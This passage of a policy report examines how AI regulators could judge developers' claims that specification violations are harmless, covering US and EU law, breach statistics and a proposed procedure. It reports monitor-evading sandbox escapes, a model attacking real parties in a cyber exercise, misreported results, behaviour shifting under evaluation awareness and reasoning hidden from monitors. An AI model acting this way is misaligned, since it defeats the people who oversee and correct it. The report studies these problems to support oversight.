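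The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also require a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and prohibit materially misleading statements about it, with the same exception for good faith. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas in California it must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording could make it harder to satisfy the law with vague promises, and detailed promises are also easier to break.

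New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It defines these incidents the same way California does, which leaves many harmless incidents unreported there too.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As in California, the penalty depends on severity, and members of the public can't sue under the act. Even a trivial first violation raises the limit for later ones, which gives a developer some reason to contest it.

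One clause preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for an alleged harm. That argument is about who caused the harm, so it does not help a developer that broke its framework without hurting anyone.

New York, unlike California, will have a dedicated office to run its law, housed in the Department of Financial Services and funded by large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The department could perhaps use this authority to say how developers should report small breaches and what evidence they should attach. It could hardly promise that no one would be penalized, because the act gives the Attorney General the power to sue developers that break their frameworks.

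### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 6, a provider can decide that its system on the list doesn't pose a significant risk if the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts résumés into a standard format might qualify, but one that scores applicants would not. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

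The provider must document its assessment that the system isn't high-risk before putting the system on the market, register the system, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks for it, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the provider was wrong, Article 80 of the EU AI Act requires it to evaluate the system, and it can then order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules can also be fined.

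The provider carries a burden of production, since it must have a written assessment ready, but in effect it approves its own claim, and the regulator has to find a reason to doubt the assessment before reopening the matter. However, the provider is claiming that the rules don't apply, rather than that breaking them did no harm.

The act is much stricter once a system counts as high-risk. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system noncompliant must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate." That wording allows a mild remedy when the fault is small, but it doesn't allow the provider to do nothing. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A provider that judges its own deviation harmless therefore still has to fix it, but may not have to report it.

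Under Article 83, the authority must require a European AI provider to correct even formal noncompliance, such as a missing conformity mark, an incorrect declaration or absent technical documents, and may set a deadline for doing so. If the problem persists, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system. An American car maker with a misprinted label, by contrast, has a good chance of never having to correct it on cars already sold, though recalling cars costs much more than rewriting a declaration.

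These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It also proposed ending registration for systems that providers had assessed as not high-risk, which would make it harder for outsiders to find and challenge bad assessments.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. One of these rules divides the burden of proof almost exactly as NHTSA does. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that create systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Under Article 52, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If it can't demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments and the extra duties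 apply.

The threshold is rough, because computing power is a poor predictor of what a particular model will do. But Article 52 only determines which duties a provider has. It doesn't help a provider that has failed to meet one of them.

Providers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to demonstrate that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. A provider that doesn't follow an approved code has to do so by other adequate means. The provider carries the burden in either case, but signing makes it easier to meet.

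The code comes closer than any of the statutes to requiring developers to record their deviations. Signatories must write a safety and security framework and periodically assess whether they have followed it. The assessment must include any non-adherence and the reasons for it. If these suggest that it might happen again, the signatory must plan how to correct it. Anthropic's 2024 review would fit this format well. A signatory can presumably explain in its assessment that a lapse was trivial, but the code has no procedure for the Commission's AI Office to accept the explanation and close the matter.

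Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider infringed the rules intentionally or negligently, and must consider the gravity of the infringement when setting the amount. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. In California, it would face at most $1 million per violation, which might be less than the cost of correcting the model.

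### No counterpart to the petition

None of these laws has an equivalent of the inconsequentiality petition. The table shows what happens instead when a developer admits a deviation and says it was harmless.

| Law | Who must establish a disputed breach | What proof of harmlessness can do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Reduce the penalty | $1 million per violation |
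| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General | Reduce the penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A national authority | Justify a milder remedy and reduce the fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Reduce the fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, have no petition for excusing harmless violations, partly because they have no recall. They let the state collect a penalty from a developer that violates its framework, but their penalty provisions don't let the state order the developer to correct the model or tell users about the breach, so the penalty is all a developer could be excused from. The EU does require correction, at least for high-risk systems, and makes no exception for harmless deviations.

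Developers will still get away with small breaches, because no authority pursues every breach. An Attorney General who reads about a three-day delay and does nothing has excused it, just as NHTSA excused the misprinted Audi placards. But NHTSA had to see Volkswagen's argument, invite comments and publish its reasons, while an Attorney General who doesn't sue has to do none of these. As a result, other developers can't learn from the decision, and the public can't tell whether anyone examined the claim.

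## Measuring whether an AI deviation is harmless

To prove a deviation harmless, a developer has to measure how often its model breaks the rule and what happens to people when it does. The hypothetical developer has some evidence of the frequency, since its model falsely claimed to have checked a fact in 30 of 10,000 test conversations, but it knows much less about how such claims affect people.

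### Counting the breaches

The developer needs a definition of a violation that two graders would apply in the same way. Graders could disagree about how to apply "Never claim to have checked a fact when you have not". The model may have searched but opened the wrong page, or said it was "sure", which some users would take to mean that it had looked. One workable definition of a violation is that the model says it checked and the log contains no search or other lookup. A program can read the log, so graders only need to judge the wording of the answer.

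The rate also depends on which cases the developer counts. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. If those runs are included, the model got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs. Both figures are accurate, but a developer claiming harmlessness would be tempted to report only the lower one.

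The result also depends on which conversations are tested. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published behaviour specifications. A model wrote prompts aimed at particular statements in a specification, the model under test answered, and a judge model rated whether each answer adhered to the statement, true or false. Each model's score was its average over all the prompts. Like OpenAI's own compliance tests, this is a reasonable way to compare models but doesn't measure ordinary use. The study also used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, so a model that normally breaks a rule in one answer out of 300 might never break it under that setting.

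*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to put one value ahead of another, and ran them on 12 leading models. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, so comparing models' responses is an easy way to find likely violations. The study also traced some of the problems to contradictions and ambiguous wording in the specifications, so some apparent deviations may be drafting faults.

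A developer can use hard cases in a harmlessness claim if it weights them by how often they occur in real use. If 2 percent of real conversations are hard, and the model breaks the rule in 2 percent of those and 0.2 percent of the rest, the overall rate is about 0.24 percent. A test set made up half of hard cases would give 1.1 percent, nearly five times too high. One with no hard cases would give 0.2 percent, which is slightly too low, and would miss the worst breaches.

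### Errors by the grader

At these volumes a developer has to use an AI grader, which makes mistakes. Let *p* be the true breach rate, *s* the share of real breaches that the grader catches and *f* the share of compliant answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

share flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the grader catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good answers, the developer's 30 flags imply about 25 real breaches. About 20 of the flags would be real breaches and ten would be false alarms, and the grader would have missed about five breaches. If it wrongly flags 0.3 percent of good answers, all 30 flags could be false alarms. A rate this low means little unless the developer also reports the share of breaches the grader catches (*s*) and the share of good answers it wrongly flags (*f*).

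To estimate a monitor's error rates, people have to check some answers by hand. AISI did this for a monitor that looks for models cheating in AISI's tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples people had found, and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds. This is a good approach to follow, although the examples people have already found are probably easier to spot than the rest.

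Human checkers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes reviewing solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and the difference mattered. Anyone checking the hypothetical developer's grader should therefore look at the search logs as well as the conversation.

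### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the developer's staff read the 30 conversations and find that none of them led to harm. The rule of three, a shortcut in statistics, shows how little this proves. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

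(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If staff read 30 breaches and find none harmful, up to about 10 percent of all breaches could still be harmful. A service with 10 million conversations and 30,000 breaches a day could therefore be harming about 3,000 people a day.

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations cause harm, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with no harmful result. Even a fairly safe model, one that causes harm in 1 in 20,000 conversations, has only about a 22 percent chance of passing this test. If one trial is harmful, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The developer should set the number of trials and the stopping rule before testing, because a developer that keeps testing until the results look good can eventually pass a model that should have failed.

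The trials also have to be independent. A developer could reach 30,000 by running 300 prompts 100 times each, but if the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer to each prompt, the developer has evidence about only 300 situations. The upper bound is then closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

The same rule makes it laborious to check for breaches that the grader missed. If people read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no breach, up to 0.3 percent of all unflagged conversations could still contain a breach. In a test of 10,000 conversations, that could mean up to 30 missed breaches, as many as the grader flagged.

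All this assumes that someone can recognize harm, but the harm usually happens after the conversation ends. To test for it, the developer could give two groups of volunteers the same answers, some of them wrong, and add a false assurance that the model had checked the answers to one group's copies. If the volunteers who saw the assurance acted on many more of the mistakes, the breach would be harmful whenever the facts mattered, even if the facts in the original 30 conversations were trivial. This test is close to NHTSA's question about seat belts, since it measures how a breach affects people who encounter it.

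### Comparing the model with a compliant one

Some conversations would go badly even if the model followed every rule, so the developer has to show that its model does no more harm than a compliant version. The usual tool for this is a non-inferiority test, in which the developer sets a margin in advance and must show that its model is not worse than the compliant version by more than that margin.

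Let 1 percent of conversations with the compliant model end in some minor harm, such as a user repeating a false fact at work. The margin is half a percentage point. The regulator accepts a 2.5 percent chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and the developer wants a 90 percent chance of passing if the two models are equally safe. The number of trials for each model is:

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 8,300

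The 1.96 comes from the 2.5 percent error rate and the 1.28 from the 90 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call power.

Suppose the developer runs the test and finds 83 harmful conversations with the compliant model and 105 with the deviating one. The difference is about 0.27 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.59. With the same data, the developer loses if it has to prove harmlessness, because the interval extends past the 0.5 margin, but wins if the regulator has to prove harm, because the interval includes zero.

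The burden matters most when the study is small. This table uses the same 1 percent baseline and half-point margin.

| Trials per model | Chance that a developer with an equally safe model proves it | Chance that a regulator proves harm when the model is worse by the full margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 3,000 | 49% | 41% |
| 8,300 | 90% | 83% |

With 1,000 trials, whoever bears the burden of proof will probably fail to meet it, even if they are right. A developer that bears it therefore has a reason to pay for a large study. If the regulator bears it, the developer is better off with a small study or none. OpenAI's Model Spec scores show how a small test can leave a question open. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking on 596 conversations, but the margin of error for that difference is nearly four points if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.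 The scores therefore can't establish either that the later model is worse or that it is equally good.

The margin matters as much as the result. A margin of half a percentage point allows a 50 percent increase in harm over the baseline, or 50,000 more harmful conversations a day in a service that handles 10 million. That increase might be tolerable for a trivial mistake but would be outrageous for a serious injury. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. With a margin of 1 in 10,000 and the same baseline, the developer would need about 21 million conversations per model.

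A developer can need far fewer answers if it compares matched pairs. It could take each answer that falsely claims to have checked something, delete only that claim, and compare the effects of the two versions. This also avoids retraining a separate model to comply, which often changes other behaviors too. But the comparison measures only the direct effect of the false claim, and would miss any wider fault that produced it.

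The baseline should also stay fixed from one release to the next. If each new model's harm rate only has to be within half a percentage point of the previous model's, ten releases that each add 0.4 points could raise the rate from 1 percent to 5 percent without failing a test.

### Shared faults and very large numbers

A developer would need about 3 million trials without harm to show that its model's harm rate was below one in a million. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 harmful events every day. NHTSA's worry in the Takata case about small risks across a large fleet therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

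A model's errors are also linked, whereas General Motors' 271 broken belts would have failed separately. Every copy of a model has the same fault, so if it gives a wrong dose for one medicine, it may give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks in the same way. A random sample of 30,000 conversations might not include anyone asking about that medicine. The developer does have an advantage over General Motors, which had to get 261,801 vehicles to a dealer. It can often correct every copy on its own servers with one update, though such an easy correction also weakens the case for excusing the deviation.

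Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a model can try thousands of phrasings and share one that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore nearly useless for judging violations of a rule against helping people build weapons. The developer would have to hire skilled attackers and report how much time and money they spent, and even if those attackers failed, better ones might succeed.

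Use also changes after release. If 1 percent of the developer's 30,000 clean trials were medical, the developer has only 300 medical trials, and up to 1 percent of medical conversations could still be harmful. That hardly affects the overall figure while medical questions are rare. But if a hospital group adopts the model and medical questions rise to a fifth of all use, the upper bound for the whole service rises to about 0.2 percent, 20 times the original, even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

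### A deviation as a symptom

A fault in an AI model may be a sign of other faults, whereas a seat belt that locks late is not a sign that the car's brakes are bad. A model that falsely claims to have checked facts may do so because its training rewarded answers that sounded well supported, and the same training could lead it to claim that it had tested software when it had not. The original 30 conversations could therefore be harmless even if the tendency behind them is harmful.

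In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

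A developer could try to excuse this by pointing out that the model had treated the people as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

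Anthropic seems to have accepted that such incidents are evidence about the model as a whole. In its system card (a safety report published with a model) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Developers should also argue these two points separately when they claim that a deviation is harmless, since evidence that a known deviation does little damage is not evidence about what else the model might do.

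### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, so the clean results were worthless as evidence of what the cars emitted on the road. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to.

Late 2026 figures for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 are high. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, in which the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43 percent of automated audit transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 percent. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. A 6 means the awareness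 was connected to a concrete choice by the model. In a pre-release test by AISI, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网.

The two percentages measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, and the tests differed too. Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect this awareness has on the model's behavior.

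That missing estimate matters a great deal when a claim rests on tests. The table shows the worst case, in which awareness suppresses every harmful act in the affected runs but none in real use, so only the unaffected runs count as evidence.

| Share of runs affected | Runs that count, out of 30,000 | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 43% | 17,100 | 1 in 5,700 |
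| 96% | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |

The last row is surely too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as usual. The figures also come from audits and safety tests, which probably look more like tests than a question about a train timetable does. But a developer that bears the burden of persuasion would have to show that the worst case is wrong.

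Some evidence suggests that awareness of testing can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of testing increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it.

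In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to attack, so test awareness may have made its behavior worse rather than better. A regulator has no standard correction to apply to every test score. A developer should also not be allowed to dismiss bad results because the model suspected a test while relying on good results from a model that suspected one just as often.

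### Evidence from real use

The most direct way to keep the model from recognizing a test is to measure it in real conversations. The hypothetical developer's service handles 30,000 conversations in a little over four minutes. The developer could also randomly assign users to the deviating model or a corrected one and compare how often each group came back to complain of a mistake. Even the comparison that needs 21 million conversations per model would take less than five days.

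This works only after release, when people have already been exposed to the deviation. Logs may also be missing for business customers who don't let the developer keep them, and those customers may be the ones using the model for serious work. Complaints are a poor measure of harm for the same reasons as with headlamps, though a random comparison helps because users of both versions should be about equally reluctant to complain.

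A developer can instead replay old conversations to a new model before release. This is easy for plain questions but harder for agents, which use tools such as search engines and file systems, because someone has to imitate the tools' replies. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent replies can reveal the test. It says OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs automated agents that look for misbehavior. Internal use involves real requests, but a company's engineers ask for different things than the public does.

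Monitoring also depends on records that show what the model did and why. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

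### Evidence from inside the model

What a model writes about tests is not enough to show how often it recognizes them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. A developer that counted only open remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

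Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help developers check whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Researchers look for the internal pattern that represents being in a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the breach rate stays the same, the developer has some evidence that the original result would hold in real use. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organization that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access to a model's internals and may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without it.

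However, suppressing one pattern may leave others that have the same effect, or change the model in ways unrelated to tests. A steady breach rate could mean that awareness doesn't affect breaches or that the researchers suppressed the wrong pattern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A review of the measurement methods, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, concludes that no adequate methodology exists yet.

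These problems affect some deviations far more than others. If a model falsely claims to have checked a fact, the developer can detect this by comparing the model's words with its search logs across millions of real conversations, and doesn't need to run tests or examine the model's internals. For help with a biological weapon, the developer can't prove harmlessness from real use, because breaches should be extremely rare, the people seeking them will try to hide, and one success may be a catastrophe. The developer then has to rely on tests that the model may recognize and on attackers who may not be skilled enough, so it is least able to prove harmlessness for the most dangerous deviations.

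## A procedure for AI regulators

No published proposal seems to contain a complete procedure for judging claims that an AI model's specification violation is harmless. The procedure described here is new, though it adapts practice in vehicle regulation and borrows from proposals made in 2025 and 2026. Any step without a named source is original to this report.

Several steps come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models. It is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

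### What developers must report

A developer whose model breaks a rule 30,000 times a day can't report every breach, but it can report each kind of breach with an estimated rate. The regulator then has to decide which kinds matter. If developers must report only breaches that caused harm, they can decide on their own that a breach was harmless and not report it. But requiring them to report everything would make the regulator spend its time on minor breaches, such as those involving tone.

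A better threshold for reporting is the worst harm that the forbidden conduct could plausibly cause. A developer would then report that its model had failed to refuse requests about weapons, even if every answer so far was nonsense. The developer would log minor breaches for the regulator to inspect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its safety framework. The auditor would have to describe and explain any "material deviations". An annual audit could be slow to reveal a serious deviation, but the bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include any loss of control of a frontier model, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident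 has occurred. That is harder to postpone than a car maker's deadline, which runs from the company's own determination.

Another option is to make reporting voluntary. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies and researchers share information about AI incidents while keeping the affected parties confidential. Companies may be franker when they have less to fear, but they could also choose not to report embarrassing incidents. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

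### Who may claim, and how the regulator sorts claims

Only a manufacturer can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall. An AI regulator might also accept claims of harmlessness from companies that build products on another developer's model, because they know how their customers use it. Such a company should be able to make this claim only for its own product, since it usually can't examine the underlying model.

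Outsiders have no reason to file harmlessness claims, but they may have evidence of harm. The EU's AI Office already has ways to collect it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

The procedure should cover only deviations the developer did not plan. A company that wants to break a rule on purpose should ask permission first, as Zoox eventually did. Senator Ted Cruz's Sandbox Act would create a way to do this. CIO Dive describes it as a waiver program that would let developers test and launch AI products without being subject to federal rules.

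A regulator could also refuse to hear claims of harmlessness under a few rules, such as a ban on sexual content involving minors, and require developers to fix every breach. This would occasionally force an unnecessary fix, when the output was plainly gibberish, but it would avoid arguments about how much of such material is harmless.

The table sorts the remaining claims by the worst plausible harm and by whether the rule is tied to safety. A rule is tied to safety if a legislature, a regulator or the developer gave a safety reason for it.

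| Class | Example | What the developer must do | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A rule against flowery language | Log the breaches | The regulator |
| Moderate, not tied to safety | A house rule on citing sources | Hand over its evidence | The regulator |
| Moderate, tied to safety | A rule against false claims of having checked medical facts | Show that the breach is more likely than not harmless | The developer |
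| Severe | A duty to refuse help with weapons | Show with about 95 percent confidence that the breach is harmless | The developer |

The 95 percent figure is a starting point, which a regulator should adjust according to how bad each mistake would be. The regulator chooses the class and, if unsure between two, picks the higher one.

### Four places to put the burden

A regulator could instead make the developer prove every claim, as NHTSA does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes something similar for whole models, which it calls an "affirmative safety regime", and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes it for training runs. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, has some of the same features. It would require developers to disclose information about their systems to the government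 before deployment, which MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would also test the most advanced systems, and noncompliance would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

Safety cases are already in use outside AI models. Feakins and colleagues recount that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and Inside Global Tech reports that California now requires a safety case from any manufacturer seeking a permit for self-driving vehicles.

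This design's main attraction is that the company with the evidence has a reason to produce it. The *Intolerable Risk* paper also expects the design to encourage developers to release models in phases. Its drawbacks are that even trivial claims have to wait for an official and that developers have a reason to write vaguer rules. The *Domestic frontier AI regulation* paper argues that the extra work would be small because companies already assess risks before a large training run. That is plausible for training runs but less so for deviations, which are more frequent.

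A different design lets the developer decide and has an auditor check the decision. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how outside reviewers could test whether a company follows its framework. It cites research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see confidential material and assess the whole company instead of one model. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would make part of this compulsory.

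This is the fastest design for the developer and needs the fewest officials. But the company usually pays the auditor, and a wrong decision can hurt people for months before the next audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay a release until it complies in "key areas". In their proposal, the company would choose those areas and might act only on findings it agreed with.

The burden could also fall on the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would grant a similar power, which a company could challenge in federal court. The negotiators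 had published no text, so outsiders could not tell who would have to prove what.

When the regulator bears the burden of proof, developers don't have to defend harmless deviations, and officials can't enforce a company's internal document as law without showing a risk. But the company holds most of the evidence. The bill reduces this problem by setting a low standard of proof, since "adequate evidence" may mean much less than "more likely than not". A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

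The remaining design varies the burden by class of deviation, as in the table of classes. None of these bills does this in the same way. The FRONTIER Act again comes closest, relying on audits for ordinary compliance and on emergency orders for the gravest risks. It also gives larger developers more duties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains, but a developer's size does not determine how serious its deviation is. The main objection to a varying burden is that companies will fight over the class. A developer that gets its deviation labelled minor has nearly won, so a weak regulator could lose the dispute over classification before the evidence is considered.

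### What a filing must contain

NHTSA lets manufacturers decide how much evidence to file. An AI regulator should be more specific, because developers design their own tests. A filing should contain:

- the exact rule, with a dated copy of the specification in force when the breach occurred
- the breach rate, the sampling method and the grader's error rates
- every test the developer ran on the question, including those it abandoned
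- the cause of the breach, if known, and any related behavior the developer looked for
- the uses for which the developer claims harmlessness
- the cost of a fix and its side effects

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that safety claims also depend on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without prescribing how companies make them. A filing should also state each decision and its date, because a margin of acceptable harm that the developer chose after seeing the results is worth very little.

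For minor deviations, none of this is necessary. A log entry with the rule, the rate and two or three examples should be enough.

### The model in the meantime

Owners of recalled cars often wait years while a petition is pending, and the manufacturer does nothing in the meantime. By contrast, CustomsMobile's *§ 242.9*, a copy of an American federal rail safety rule, requires a company that petitions for a waiver to keep complying while the regulator considers the petition.

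The rail rule is the better default for AI, but withdrawing a model overnight could hurt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. A regulator can usually demand something narrower than withdrawal. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover only certain users, purposes or means of access. It would also apply to modified versions of the model, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning.

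Governments have already begun to use or claim such powers. Rep. Lieu's office cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

For a severe violation, the developer should block or restrict the behavior within days and keep the restriction until the regulator decides. For a moderate one, the developer could leave the model in service but warn users. For a minor deviation, the developer need not change anything.

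The regulator also needs a deadline, and the law must specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Granting the claim automatically would reward companies for filing long, complicated claims with an overworked agency. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it should therefore have to correct the model when the deadline passes without a decision. This is hard on a developer that filed promptly, but it leaves the developer no worse off than if its claim had failed.

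### Who repeats the tests

Someone other than the developer should repeat the main test in every severe case and in a random sample of the others. The regulator could do this itself. The European Commission has the legal power to run its own evaluations, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 people in the responsible unit. That unit could not retest every claim from every large developer.

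Outside auditors could do more of the assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department license private verifiers and order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless the victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would attract more firms to the business, but a merely careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license.

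Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the company's, disclose financial ties, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They sort audits into four levels by how much confidence each provides. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A regulator should therefore assume that a determined company could still fool its auditor.

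### What the regulator publishes

NHTSA publishes the reasons for its decisions, and an AI regulator should do the same for grants, denials and withdrawn claims. But a filing about weapons may contain prompts that defeat a safeguard, and publishing those prompts would do more harm than the deviation itself.

The FRONTIER Act has a workable rule for audit reports. The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and similar material, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. For the largest developers' assessments, officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to rule. The bill gives the public no right to challenge redactions, and it exempts the assessments from freedom-of-information requests.

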